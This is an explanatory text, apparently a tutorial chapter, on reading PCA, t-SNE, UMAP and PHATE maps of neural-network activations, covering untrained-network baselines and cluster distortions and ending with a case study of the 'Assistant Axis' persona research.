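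A plot in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) has this problem. The researchers trained small transformers to infer a linear rule from a few examples in the input. They trained each model on a different pool of rules, ranging from a single rule to an unlimited number. A model can solve the task with a general method that works for new rules, or by learning the specific rules in its pool. The researchers recorded the models' outputs on the same inputs at many checkpoints and ran one PCA on all the models together. For pools of intermediate size, the models' paths in the plot first bent towards the general method and then turned towards the memorised rules.

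The researchers warn that such turning points aren't necessarily meaningful and need independent support. They found this support in a separate measurement, the models' error on new rules, which reached its minimum when PC2 turned and then rose as the models specialised. A generic arc would not explain this match, which recurred across models that turned at different times.

PC1 is harder to interpret as a discovery about strategy, because it closely followed each model's error on the shared inputs and so mainly tracked overall progress. The curves also depended on which checkpoints were included. Spacing them evenly through training gave noticeably different curves from spacing them more densely at the start, because PCA gives more weight to periods with more rows in the data.

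### What untrained transformers inherit from the data

A network with random weights still receives structured inputs. The same word gets the same embedding every time, and similar images produce similar numbers. Random layers distort these similarities but do not erase them, so clusters can appear before the network has learned anything.

*To Align or Not To Align* (2026) compared image models by checking which images were among each other's ten nearest neighbours. Two untrained copies of the same architecture, with different random weights, agreed on 72% to 89% of these neighbours. Different families of architecture agreed on about 54% on average. So most of the local arrangement in an untrained model comes from the images and the architecture. Training then moved every model far from its starting arrangement.

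Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether the features that SAEs find are easier to explain in trained models than in random ones. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each SAE, a language model explained 100 features using texts that activated them. It then used the explanations to predict which tokens in other examples activated each feature. The researchers scored the explanations by the AUROC of these predictions.

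The researchers repeated this with several kinds of random network. Some had the weights from before training. Others had new random weights that matched the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix, with or without the trained embeddings. The researchers also tested the trained network with a new random vector for each occurrence of a token.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores of the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the control with random token vectors scored near chance. The scores therefore depended much more on consistent token vectors than on trained weights. In smaller models the randomised networks did somewhat worse. Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers may preserve sparse structure already present in language or create some of it themselves, but do not settle which.

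In randomised networks, the features mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas in trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which fits the idea that they represent more abstract properties. A PCA cluster of states that share a token is therefore weak evidence of learning. A cluster of states from different words with related meanings is stronger evidence, provided that it doesn't also appear in the untrained network.

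The networks with matched weight sizes also resembled the trained model more than the networks at initialisation did. If the initial weights are the only baseline, a difference in scale can look like learned structure. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the rest shows how much of a pattern was already available before the first block.

Even untrained networks can produce striking patterns. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) plotted every coordinate of a network's states across layers and found a diamond-shaped lattice. The lattice also appeared in randomly initialised language, image and audio models. Training only skewed it and made its density uneven. No single coordinate followed the lattice, which came from overlaying many nearly independent paths.

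Other patterns appear only with training, such as the dominant PC1 that Delisle and Tan found in Pythia-160M but not in its untrained copies. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025), PCA plots of randomly initialised token embeddings had no visible structure at first and became organised during training. Embeddings copied from a trained model were organised from the start and changed only slightly.

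*Perturbation* (2026) tested whether seven untrained copies of the language model RoBERTa-large shared a pattern in how effects transferred from one text to another. It averaged the correlation over all 21 pairs of copies, then repeated the calculation 10,000 times after permuting the columns of the tables. The permuted tables gave a higher average correlation 72% of the time, so there was no sign of a shared pattern when the texts had no tokens in common. Untrained controls reproduce some patterns almost completely and others not at all, and a researcher can't reliably guess which without running the control.

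### Patterns that depart from the null model

A wave or an arc in a PCA plot can reflect real structure. Kitouni and colleagues trained networks on nuclear physics and found that the embeddings of proton and neutron numbers formed a helix in PCA plots. Because the inputs are ordered numbers, smoothness alone could produce such curves, which are called phantom oscillations. Kitouni and colleagues replied to this objection that their plots differed from phantom oscillations in ways that made sense physically.

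Phantom oscillations can be recognised because each component has its own frequency and slower waves explain more variance. In the nuclear networks, one of the first three components separated even proton numbers from odd ones. A pattern that alternates with every step is the fastest wave the sequence can contain, so it would come last under a smooth null model. Nuclear physics does predict a difference between even and odd numbers, because protons and neutrons tend to form pairs that make a nucleus more stable.

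Training on different targets provided a further control. The helix appeared when a network learned to predict binding energy (the energy needed to pull a nucleus apart), but not when it learned only other properties. The even-odd split was strongest in networks trained on separation energies (the energies needed to remove particles from a nucleus). The proton and neutron numbers had the same order in every case, so order alone can't explain these differences.

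Kitouni and colleagues also compared components from the second-to-last layer with terms from established theories. The first component resembled the main term for the size of the nucleus, the seventh resembled the even-odd pattern of the pairing term, and the fifth resembled the staircase pattern that nuclear shell theory predicts. The match with the first component is the least persuasive, because PC1 of a smooth sequence also shows a steady upward trend. Smoothness is much less likely to produce the staircase or the even-odd pattern. However, searching many components for the best match to many terms raises the chance of a coincidence, so the agreement would be even stronger evidence if the researchers had specified each match in advance.

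Schiffman's more recent experiments measured the difference between learned structure and a null model. Three transformers learned the same sequence of four symbols with fixed transition probabilities, each from a different random start. The three-dimensional subspaces they used for the task were nearly perpendicular, at angles of 75 to 90 degrees, so comparing directions would have suggested they had nothing in common. Schiffman instead used canonical correlation analysis, which looks for weighted combinations of the scores in one network that correlate as strongly as possible with combinations in another. The correlations averaged about 0.99. Untrained networks and random subspaces also gave high correlations, probably because all the networks received the same symbols. The clearest gap was in the third and weakest correlation, which was 0.95 for trained networks, 0.45 for untrained ones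 and 0.16 for random subspaces.

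## Maps made with t-SNE and UMAP

A PCA plot shows two components at a time, so groups of states that differ a little along each of twenty components can overlap in every plot. t-SNE and UMAP instead place every state on a flat map, with close neighbours in the original space close together on the map. These maps often show separate islands where a PCA plot shows a single cloud. The formulas behind the maps limit what we can infer from an island, so it may not represent a kind of state that the network typically occupies.

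### t-SNE step by step

t-SNE comes from van der Maaten and Hinton's *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008). It computes one set of probabilities from the original states and another from the map, then moves the points on the map until the two sets match as closely as possible.

Suppose we start at state xᵢ and pick another state at random, favouring close ones according to a bell curve of width σᵢ. The probability of picking xⱼ is

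p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖²/2σᵢ²)

where the sum covers every state except xᵢ. The user sets a perplexity, and the program searches for the width σᵢ that gives each state that perplexity:

perplexity = 2^H, where H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

Perplexity is a soft count of neighbours. A state with a probability of 1/30 on each of 30 other states has a perplexity of 30. Typical values are between 5 and 50.

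In the earlier four-state example, the squared distances from (2, 1) to the other states are 2, 18 and 20. A perplexity of 2 requires a width of about 2.1, which gives probabilities of 77%, 13% and 10%. Although the state has only one close neighbour, almost a quarter of the probability goes to the two states on the far side of the mean. In the same way, a perplexity larger than the number of states in a group links the group to states outside it.

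The program then combines the two directions for each pair of states:

pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

These values add up to 1 over all ordered pairs. The points on the map, y₁ to yₙ, have similarities of their own:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖ≠ₗ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

The cost is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

cost = Σᵢ≠ⱼ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ)

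The program reduces the loss by gradient descent, moving the points in many small steps. It moves a pair of points closer together if qᵢⱼ is smaller than pᵢⱼ and farther apart if qᵢⱼ is larger. Placing close neighbours far apart raises the loss a lot, while placing distant states close together raises it only a little. The final map can depend on where the points start.

The similarity on the map falls off more slowly than a bell curve because a flat map has too little room. In ten dimensions, eleven points can all be the same distance from one another, which is impossible on a plane. If the map showed small distances accurately, it would have to place many moderately distant states much too far away. With a bell curve, the many weak attractions from those states would pull all the points together in the centre. Van der Maaten and Hinton call this the crowding problem.

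In t-SNE, similarity falls off more slowly with map distance than it would under a bell curve, which stretches large distances much more than small ones. An unnormalised similarity of 0.5 corresponds to a map distance r of 0.83 under the bell curve exp(−r²) and 1 under t-SNE's formula. For a similarity of 0.01, the distances are 2.1 and 9.9. This opens up gaps between groups, so the width of a gap depends partly on the formula and is a poor measure of how different the groups are.

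The map also preserves little information about density, so its most crowded spot need not be where the original states are densest. Suppose two distant groups have the same shape and the same number of states, but one is a tenth as wide as the other. Its widths σᵢ are also a tenth as large, so its neighbour probabilities are the same and the two islands come out about equally crowded. The number of states in an island can still show how common that kind of state is in the reference set.

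### How UMAP differs

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, start from a graph that links each state to its k nearest neighbours. In the notation of *Dimensionality Reduction using Elastic Measures* (2022), a link has the weight

v(j|i) = exp((ρᵢ − dᵢⱼ)/σᵢ)

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two states and ρᵢ is the distance from xᵢ to its nearest neighbour. The program again adjusts σᵢ for each state. It combines the two directions as

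vᵢⱼ = v(j|i) + v(i|j) − v(j|i)v(i|j)

This is the probability that at least one of two independent links exists. On the map, the similarity is

wᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + a‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²ᵇ)

with a ≈ 1.93 and b ≈ 0.79 as the defaults listed in *Enhancing cluster analysis via topological manifold learning* (2022). UMAP doesn't divide these similarities by a total over all pairs. Its cost is a cross-entropy for each pair:

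cost = Σᵢ≠ⱼ [vᵢⱼ log(vᵢⱼ/wᵢⱼ) + (1 − vᵢⱼ) log((1 − vᵢⱼ)/(1 − wᵢⱼ))]

The first term of UMAP's cost function pulls linked states together, and the second pushes unlinked ones apart. *Probabilistic Foundations of Fuzzy Simplicial Sets for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) interprets each weight as the probability of a link and derives the cost function by assuming that the links are independent.

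In practice, the software applies attraction only between linked points and repulsion only to a random sample of pairs. *Relating tSNE and UMAP to Classical Dimensionality Reduction* (Draganov and Dohn, 2024) cites evidence that these shortcuts substantially change the objective the program minimises, so the published objective is an imperfect guide to the finished map.

The most visible difference between UMAP and t-SNE is that UMAP's stronger attraction makes clusters more compact and pronounced. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review by 21 specialists, places both methods on one spectrum from attraction to repulsion and reports that the choice of link weights matters little. Some of the empty space around a UMAP cluster therefore comes from the balance of these forces rather than from the data.

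UMAP discards some distance information before it lays out the map. It weights the links from a state to its neighbours using only how much farther each one is than the nearest, so the link to the nearest neighbour always has the maximum weight of 1. A state whose nearest neighbours are at distances 5, 6 and 7 therefore has the same outgoing weights as a remote state whose nearest neighbours are at 105, 106 and 107.

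Draganov and Dohn show that UMAP can respond unintuitively to changes in the data. They gave it points on a flat plane, then added either a line of points sticking straight up from the plane or heavy noise in the third dimension. The maps hardly changed. But adding 10 or 20 points on the surface of a rolled-up sheet changed its map considerably, although the sheet's shape was the same. PCA's maps changed considerably when the plane data were altered, but hardly changed when points were added to the rolled-up sheet.

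### PHATE and units that change during training

PHATE is a method for data that vary continuously. It converts distances into the probabilities of a random walk that steps from each point to nearby ones. If P is the table of probabilities for one step, Pᵗ is the table for t steps. The distance between points i and j is

‖log Pᵗ(i) − log Pᵗ(j)‖

where Pᵗ(i) is row i of the table. Two points are therefore close if walks from them tend to reach the same places. PHATE then looks for a map whose distances match these as well as possible, a procedure called multidimensional scaling (MDS).

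Gigante, Krishnaswamy and colleagues adapted PHATE to training in *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks* (2019), and called their version M-PHATE. Each point on the map is one unit after one epoch, or pass through the training data. M-PHATE describes the unit by its activations on a fixed set of inputs, standardised to mean 0 and variance 1. The graph links similar units within an epoch, and links each unit to itself in other epochs.

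"Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks" tests M-PHATE on a small classifier of handwritten digits with three layers of 64 units, trained for 300 epochs. Within an epoch, the M-PHATE map kept only 26% of each unit's ten nearest neighbours, but ordinary t-SNE kept just 6%. Across epochs, M-PHATE kept 95% and t-SNE 96%. The speed at which units moved on the M-PHATE map correlated with the speed at which the validation loss changed, at 0.81. The correlation was only 0.25 for PHATE without the links that build the order of training into the graph, so the improvement came largely from those links.

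Gigante and colleagues also compared eight networks, including some that had to memorise random labels or random pixels. The more a network memorised, the less its units spread out on the map (correlation −0.98). The pattern is striking for such a small sample, but measuring the spread in the original activations would test it more directly.

*Multiway Multislice PHATE* (Xie, Kohler-Voinov and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. Each point on its maps represents one unit at one time step in one epoch. On simulated systems with known behaviour, the maps recovered the general order of the changes and distinguished two kinds of transition.

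Both methods show which units behave alike and when that changes, so they don't directly show which states are typical. To show typical states, each point would have to represent the network's state on one input at one checkpoint and be linked to its state on the same input at other checkpoints.

### Activation atlases

An activation atlas turns a map of states into a chart of pictures. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, applied the idea to InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014:

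1. Run one million images through the network and record the state at one random location in each image, avoiding the edges. At a given layer, each state might have 512 numbers.
2. Use UMAP to place the states on a two-dimensional map.
3. Lay a grid over the map and average the original states within each cell.
4. Generate an image that would produce roughly that average state, and draw it in the cell.

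The size of the picture can show how many states the cell contains. The label is the class, such as "seashore", that the cell's states support most on average.

At a middle layer, one region of the map showed animal heads, which gave way to fur, legs and then the ground. Sandy ground blended into beaches and open water. Another region showed people, although very few of the classes are kinds of people. Concepts were more specific in later layers. Sand and water appeared separately in a middle layer but together in a late one.

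In an atlas, a "typical" state is the average of the states that fall in the same square of a UMAP map. Each picture shows this average, with the drawbacks described earlier, rather than a medoid or any other recorded state. The image generator can produce a convincing picture even if the network never enters the average state. If UMAP places dissimilar states in one square, the picture blends them. A kind of state is common if the sample contains many examples of it.

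Carter and colleagues acknowledge that averaging by grid cell, unlike k-means, doesn't ensure that the averages are close to real clusters of states. They tried k-means and two other clustering methods, but judged the pictures worse and harder to interpret. They also warn that the grid size and map settings can change the result, that an atlas shows only kinds of states present in the sample, and that atlases of two slightly different models are hard to compare. In their experience, 100,000 states were often enough. In 2025, de Bodt and colleagues advised against any further computation on two-dimensional maps, because distortions in the map carry over into the results. This advice would also apply to averaging by grid cell.

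Carter and colleagues tested predictions they drew from the atlas. In the states that supported "great white shark", they noticed a picture that resembled the red stitching on a baseball. Pasting a small baseball into a photo of a grey whale changed the network's answer to "great white shark". They tried ten such patches on 1,000 images of the relevant class, and about two in five images switched to the intended wrong class. This is good evidence that some cells showed features the network uses. But the researchers chose the patches from promising comparisons in one model, so the success rate doesn't show how reliable a randomly chosen cell is.

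### One map for strong and weak clusters

A wide gap between islands on a t-SNE map doesn't show that the underlying states are well separated. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proved that strongly clustered and barely clustered states can have exactly the same t-SNE maps.

They measured clustering with the silhouette score. For each state, let a be its average distance to the others in its cluster, and b its average distance to the states in the nearest other cluster. The score is

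silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

averaged over all states. A score of 1 means perfect separation, 0 means almost none, and negative scores mean that clusters overlap.

Suppose the states form two groups, with a squared distance of 1 between states in the same group and 9 between states in different groups. The ordinary distances are 1 and 3, so the silhouette is (3 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.67. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes the ordinary distances to √101 ≈ 10.05 and √109 ≈ 10.44, and the silhouette falls to about 0.04.

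Adding 100 to every squared distance doesn't change the t-SNE map. With σ² = 2, for example, the weight in the first formula is exp(−1/4) for a pair in the same group and exp(−9/4) for a pair in different groups. Adding 100 multiplies both by exp(−25). This factor appears in every term of the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels and every probability stays the same. The perplexity therefore leads to the same width, and the rest of the procedure doesn't use the original distances.

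States with these distances can exist. We can give each state its own extra coordinate, set to √50 for that state and 0 for the others. Any two states then differ by √50 in two of the new coordinates, which adds 50 + 50 = 100 to their squared distance.

The general theorem applies to any division of the states into clusters of two or more, as long as the silhouette is well defined. For any fraction between 0 and 1, another dataset exists whose silhouette is that fraction of the original's and which has exactly the same set of possible t-SNE maps at every perplexity. Bergam and colleagues built such a dataset from measurements of 2,638 cells. Its clusters were much weaker than the original's, but its map was practically indistinguishable from the original map.

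One reply is that ignoring a constant added to every squared distance is useful. In a table with 4,096 columns, independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.11 in each activation would add about 100 to every squared distance, give or take about 2, but t-SNE would still find the two real groups. Bergam and colleagues accept that ignoring the constant may help filter out such noise. Adding a constant also keeps the distances in the same order, so each state keeps the same nearest neighbours.

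The map can therefore correctly show two groups but give a badly wrong impression of how distinct they are. Researchers need the original distances to tell whether a network has two separate modes or one broad range of states that are slightly more common at each end.

Researchers often reduce the states with PCA before running t-SNE, which breaks the exact equality. In experiments by Bergam and colleagues, datasets with very different silhouette scores still produced similar maps after this step. UMAP also produced nearly the same islands for the cells and their impostor, but arranged them differently.

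### Small changes that redraw the map

The same property can make a map unstable. Suppose four states A, B, C and D form the pairs AB and CD, with squared distances of 1 within pairs and 9 between them. In a second dataset, the pairs are AC and BD. Adding 10,000 to every squared distance in both datasets makes each one either 10,001 or 10,009. Each squared distance then differs between the datasets by at most 0.08%, but t-SNE still pairs the states differently on the two maps.

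Bergam and colleagues proved that for any two maps of n points that t-SNE can produce, there are two datasets that produce them and whose squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small percentage. In their demonstration with 200 points, all nearly the same distance apart, changes of at most about 1% produced completely different maps. UMAP was also extremely unstable on these points.

The risk depends on how similar the distances already are. For Gaussian states, the squared distances between states have the same relative spread as the squared distances from the mean, so they become more similar as the effective dimension grows. Changes of 1% are a real danger when the effective dimension is in the thousands, but should matter much less when it is around 50.

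A single added point can also hide the clusters in a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clear clusters. When they added one point at the mean, the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map, but the PCA projection hardly changed. High-dimensional samples are closer to their mean than to one another, so the new point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others and received a large share of their neighbour probability.

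It is safer to leave averages out of the table when running t-SNE, although adding the mean to see where it lands seems natural when studying typical states. Adding one point affected UMAP less, but adding several could still change the shape of the clusters considerably.

Maps of text embeddings have the same weakness. Bergam and colleagues took embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics and added 220 points made by mixing averages of the data. The added points could halve the topics' silhouette score on the t-SNE map. Adding 1,100 distant outliers did not weaken the clusters.

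### Why outliers disappear

The distant outliers had so little effect because t-SNE cannot show how extreme they are. Each state's neighbour probabilities add up to 1, even if its nearest neighbour is very far away. t-SNE then combines each pair's probabilities in both directions, so with n states, each has a total weight of at least 1/(2n), half the average of 1/n. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose this minimum because an outlier with almost no weight would have no well-defined place on the map.

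On the map, though, a point's similarities to the others shrink towards zero as it moves away from them. A very distant point's similarities would be too small to match its guaranteed weight, so the procedure moves it closer to the others.

Bergam and colleagues derived a limit on how extreme an outlier can appear in a t-SNE map. They measured this as the width of the empty gap between the outlier and all the other points, divided by the diameter of those points or by 1, whichever is larger. For a large number of points, the value in a final t-SNE map cannot exceed about 3.27, however extreme the outlier is in the original data. In practice, values above 0.2 were rare.

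They also mapped 5,050 records from a financial dataset, 50 of them fraudulent. PCA kept most of the fraudulent records separate from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them in. UMAP also hides outliers, and tends to place them deep inside clusters, while t-SNE more often leaves them at the edge. A token with a massive activation could therefore appear beside ordinary tokens on either kind of map, even if its state vector is a hundred times as long as theirs.

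### Judging a network by its map

Researchers often use these maps to argue that a network has learned good features. They usually reason that if the classes form separate clusters, the network has learned to distinguish them. Draganov and Dohn found 45 papers that include t-SNE or UMAP maps of a network's internal states.

Researchers informally tested whether colleagues in their department could identify the worst stage of a network's training from t-SNE and UMAP maps. They slowly trained a classifier of handwritten digits and mapped the states in its last convolutional layer at four stages. The classifier's accuracy was 72% at one stage and above 90% at the other three. The colleagues picked the worst stage about half the time.

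Guessing would succeed a quarter of the time, so the maps provided some information, but far too little given a difference of around 20 percentage points. Draganov and Dohn don't give the number of colleagues, and the test used only one network. The maps may not be the only problem, since the convolutional layer could already separate the digits well while the layers after it used that information badly. Either way, separate islands are weak evidence that a network performs well.

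### What the maps preserve

Bergam and colleagues proved that islands on a map don't imply strong clusters in the states, but not that islands are usually false. They cite earlier proofs, from 2018 and 2019, that t-SNE keeps round clusters apart if they are sufficiently well separated. They also cite work that found real datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE did not show. These datasets didn't meet the conditions of the proofs.

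There is stronger evidence that t-SNE and UMAP preserve local neighbours than that they preserve the overall pattern of distances. Draganov and Dohn cite a comparison in which the two methods preserved local neighbours better than most classical methods, although PCA sometimes did best. De Bodt and colleagues tested six methods on four datasets and measured how many of each point's ten nearest neighbours remained among its ten nearest on the map. t-SNE did best on this measure, while PCA and MDS did best at preserving the overall pattern of distances.

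One of those datasets contained a language model's vectors for 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia. Both t-SNE and UMAP showed many islands with recognisable topics, such as video games and mathematics. The first two principal components explained only 6.6% of the variance, and the PCA plot showed no clear groups. t-SNE and UMAP therefore have an advantage over PCA for finding unexpected groups in a large set of states.

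t-SNE and UMAP maps did worse when the data varied smoothly. In a dataset of 20,300 cells from developing brain tissue, PHATE showed a continuous path from young to old cells, but UMAP and especially t-SNE split the cells into clusters and hid the path. They could likewise make a network's internal states look like separate kinds when the states change gradually, for example with a text's level of formality.

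### Checking a map

Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson warned in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (2016) that these maps are easy to misread. Several quick checks can help readers avoid mistakes.

Drawing the map with several random seeds and a range of perplexities or neighbour counts shows which islands depend on a particular seed or setting. The starting positions should vary too, because many programs begin from an informative layout instead of a random one, and runs may agree only because they share that layout. Agreement across seeds and settings still can't show whether the clusters are weak, because the impostor datasets have the same possible maps as the originals at every perplexity.

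Measuring distances in the original space shows how far apart the islands are. For each island, a researcher can compare the average distance between its states with their average distance to the nearest other island. In the worked example, the second distance is 3 times the first before adding the constant and 1.04 times afterwards. Choosing the islands by eye and testing them on the same states makes them look more separate than they are, so the comparison also needs new states or a null model. Groups with a low ratio can still be real, as the noise example shows, but they can't be described as far apart. The share of nearest neighbours that the map preserves is also worth reporting.

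A PCA plot beside the map can show what t-SNE and UMAP tend to lose, such as outliers, gradual change and the overall arrangement. If the map has islands but the PCA plot has a continuous band, the next step is to look at the states between the islands. If the PCA plot shows no groups, that is only weak evidence that there are none when its two components explain a small share of the variance, so later components are worth checking too.

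Colouring the points by state length, token position and source text can show whether an island reflects one of these instead of a shared meaning. Clustering and the search for each group's medoid should use the original states or a reasonable number of their principal components. The map can then display the result.

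## A full case: the default Assistant persona

Companies train chat models to answer as a helpful assistant, but the models can also answer as a judge or a ghost when prompted to. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped the personas that three chat models can play and looked for the default one, the Assistant, among them. The models were Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, both from 2024, and Qwen 3 32B, from 2025. The study covers nearly the whole procedure, from choosing a reference set to changing states while the model runs.

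### From 275 roles to a table of averages

The researchers built a separate table for each model:

1. They drew up 275 roles with the help of another language model. The roles included editor, consultant, jester, hermit and leviathan.
2. For each role, they combined five system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation) with 240 questions. This gave 1,200 responses per role, or 330,000 per model.
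3. A judge model graded each response from 0 to 3. A refusal scored 0, and an offer to help without playing the role scored 1. A response that showed some of the role's attributes but still identified itself as an AI scored 2, and full role-play scored 3.
4. They averaged the residual stream at a middle layer over all tokens of each response, then averaged over the responses that passed the filter. Full and partial role-play produced separate vectors, so one role could fill two rows.
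5. They subtracted the mean of all the rows and ran PCA.

The tables had 448 rows for Gemma, 463 for Qwen and 377 for Llama.

The filter is needed because models often don't follow a role prompt. Without it, a role's average would mix role-play with ordinary Assistant answers, and every role would look closer to the Assistant than it is. All roles start with the same questions, but filtering removes different questions for different roles, so some of the differences between rows may come from the questions.

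### Few components for roles, many for chat

The first 4 components explained 70% of the variance between the rows for Gemma, as did the first 8 for Qwen and the first 19 for Llama. But the same persona space explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in ordinary chat responses.

Averaging explains most of the gap, because it shrinks variation within each role, such as differences in topic and format. Even if the role accounted for only 25% of the variance between single responses, averaging 1,200 independent responses would raise its share to more than 99%. A few components can describe how the role averages differ, but describing what the model does in a conversation may take many more.

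The number of components also depends on the data in the table. Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 character traits, such as "dramatic". For each trait, they took the average state when a prompt encouraged it and subtracted the average state when a prompt discouraged it. Explaining 70% of the variance then took 7 components instead of 19 for Llama, 4 instead of 8 for Qwen, and still 4 for Gemma.

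### Naming a component

To name a component, a researcher measures the cosine similarity between each role vector and the component, then reads the roles at both ends. These are the five most extreme roles at each end in Gemma:

| Component | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| PC1 | engineer, reviewer, planner, detective, evaluator | bohemian, hermit, wind, wraith, bard |
| PC2 | synthesizer, theorist, architect, ecosystem, scout | amateur, chameleon, presenter, tutor, teacher |
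| PC3 | mechanic, tutor, procrastinator, fool, instructor | philosopher, simulacrum, virus, purist, avatar |

PC1 is easy to interpret. One end has careful, professional roles that resemble a chat assistant, and the other has fantastical or bohemian ones. PC3 is much harder to interpret, and several names would probably fit it. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretations of the components other than the Assistant direction came mainly from qualitative impressions, with help from a language model, and that steering experiments and quantitative tests would be needed to confirm them.

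Even a name that fits all ten extreme roles may not fit the hundreds in between. In *The Granularity Axis*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested their name for a different component more strictly. They thought PC1 for a set of 75 social roles represented social scale, from a single person to a nation. Five raters who had not seen the results or the original labels sorted the roles into five levels. The researchers then subtracted the average state of the two lowest levels from that of the two highest. The resulting direction had a cosine of 0.97 to 0.99 with PC1 in four models, although PCA had used no labels. The middle level, which they had not used to compute the direction, also fell between the lower and higher levels.

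A component's sign is arbitrary, so "high" and "low" can mean opposite things in two tables from the same model. In Gemma, for example, the Assistant-like roles have positive scores on PC1 in the role table, while the Assistant-like traits, such as "methodical" and "calm", have negative scores in the trait table. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) avoids the problem by listing the trait pairs with the largest loadings without calling either pole positive or negative.

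Components with similar eigenvalues cause more trouble, because changing signs can't fix them. If PC2 and PC3 have equal variance, then (PC2 + PC3)/√2 and (PC2 − PC3)/√2 describe the table equally well. Changing a few responses could then replace one pair with the other and change which roles are at the ends of each component. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, the first component explains 37% of the variance across 385 traits, the second 22% and the third less than 10%. Gaps of that size make the first two components fairly safe to name individually. When eigenvalues are close, describing the plane that the components span is better than naming each component.

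Lu and colleagues also checked whether the components agreed across the three models. Because the models have different activations, it makes no sense to compare the directions themselves, so Lu and colleagues compared how the roles were arranged along each component. For PC1, the correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models, but it was much weaker for PC3. Later components aren't always less consistent, however. In the trait tables, PC3 correlated at 0.91 between Qwen and Llama, while the lowest correlation for PC1 was just above 0.81.

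### Character or prose style

High agreement between models shows that a pattern recurs, but the name given to it can still be wrong. A state averaged over a response also reflects the response's wording. Engineers and bards write differently, so PC1 could partly separate dry prose from poetic prose.

An experiment with Gemma's base model, the version before chat training, strengthens this concern. Lu and colleagues ran the chat model's role-played responses through the base model and repeated the PCA. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the chat model's. This suggests that much of the structure existed before chat training. But both models processed the same text, so we would also expect similar components if the text determined most of the state.

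In their own study, Qin and colleagues controlled for the text by making the model process the same continuation after each role prompt. The roles kept almost the same order along the axis, with rank correlations of 0.93 for Qwen3-8B and 0.96 for Llama-3.1-8B. In a related test with matched prompts, social scale explained 94% of the relevant variance at the role prompt in Qwen, but only 4% during the identical text. In Llama it fell from 74% to 15%. So information about the role persists when the words are the same, but it is a much smaller part of the state. Repeating this test with the Assistant and Lu's roles would show how much of Lu's PC1 is prose style.

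### The most frequent state is at the edge

Lu and colleagues then projected the average default response onto the components. The Assistant was only 0.03 from the extreme on PC1 and in the middle range on the others.

Users meet the Assistant more often than any other state, yet it lies near the end of the main direction of variation. The centre of the table is an average of hundreds of roles, from consultants to ghosts, that few users ever request. PCA gives each row the same weight, regardless of how often the model plays that role in practice.

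Suppose the Assistant is at 1 on PC1 and the average role is at 0. In a table where 98% of the rows were default responses and 2% were role-play, the mean would move to 0.98. The Assistant would then be both frequent and central, although the model had not changed. A monitor that flags any state far from the mean of the role table would flag the model's normal behaviour. A better monitor would measure how far a state has moved from the default.

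### How far the choice of roles fixes the result

The researchers' choice of roles influenced what PC1 could be. A list with both evaluators and wraiths already contains a large contrast between professional and fantastical characters.

Qin and colleagues used nearly the same procedure as Lu and colleagues, including the same 240 questions, but with a different list of roles. Their 75 roles range from worried parents and community organisers to central bank governors and the president of the World Bank. With this list, PC1 followed social scale. It explained 52.6% of the variance in Qwen3-8B and 46.0% in Qwen3-32B, one of the models Lu and colleagues had studied. In the two smaller models, the social-scale direction had a cosine of only 0.23 and 0.35 with the Assistant direction. The default Assistant was also no longer near an edge. It was closest to the middle level of social scale in three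 of the four models and to the level above it in the fourth.

*Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) uses another set of personas. Its PC1 runs from refusal to frustration, PC2 separates Chinese from Indian culture, and PC3 separates a persona that uses emoji from one that uses capitals. These differences largely reflect which personas were on the list.

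Some evidence suggests that Lu's result doesn't depend entirely on the roles. PC1 of the trait tables ran roughly from conscientious to impulsive, with traits expected of an assistant at one end. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, also rebuilt the published Assistant direction from a random 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. Their version had a cosine of 0.964 with the original, about the same as the 0.969 between two of their own runs. This replication is convincing, and it shows that 275 roles are more than enough. But a random sample has roughly the same mix of roles as the full list, so the replication doesn't show whether a different kind of list would give the same direction.

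The evidence therefore supports the claim that several models have a direction separating the Assistant from theatrical characters. The stronger claim, that personas differ mainly in how much they resemble the Assistant, holds for lists of personas like Lu's but not for at least one reasonable alternative list. The January abstract called the Assistant Axis the leading component of persona space, but the abstract of the version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, says only that the models have such an axis.

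### Why the authors prefer a difference of means

For most of their experiments, Lu and colleagues didn't use PC1. They defined the Assistant Axis as a difference of means:

v = mean default state − mean of the role vectors

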